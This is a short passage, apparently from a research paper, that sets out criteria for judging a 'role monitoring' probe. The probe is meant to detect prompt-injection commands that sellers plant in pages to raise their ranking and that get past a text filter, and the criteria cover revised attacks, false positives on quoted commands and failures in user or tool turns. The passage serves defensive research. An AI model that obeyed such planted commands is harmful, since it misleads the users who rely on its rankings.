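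Role monitoring would be worth deploying if it caught most of the attacks that raised a page's ranking and got past the text filter, still caught most of them after the first attacker revised them, and flagged quoted commands only slightly more often than other clean text. If it failed only in user turns, the operator could change the prompt layout. If declared commands and honest customer questions showed the same mismatch in tool turns, the probe would be detecting a style of writing, and no threshold could separate the seller's commands from the customers' questions.
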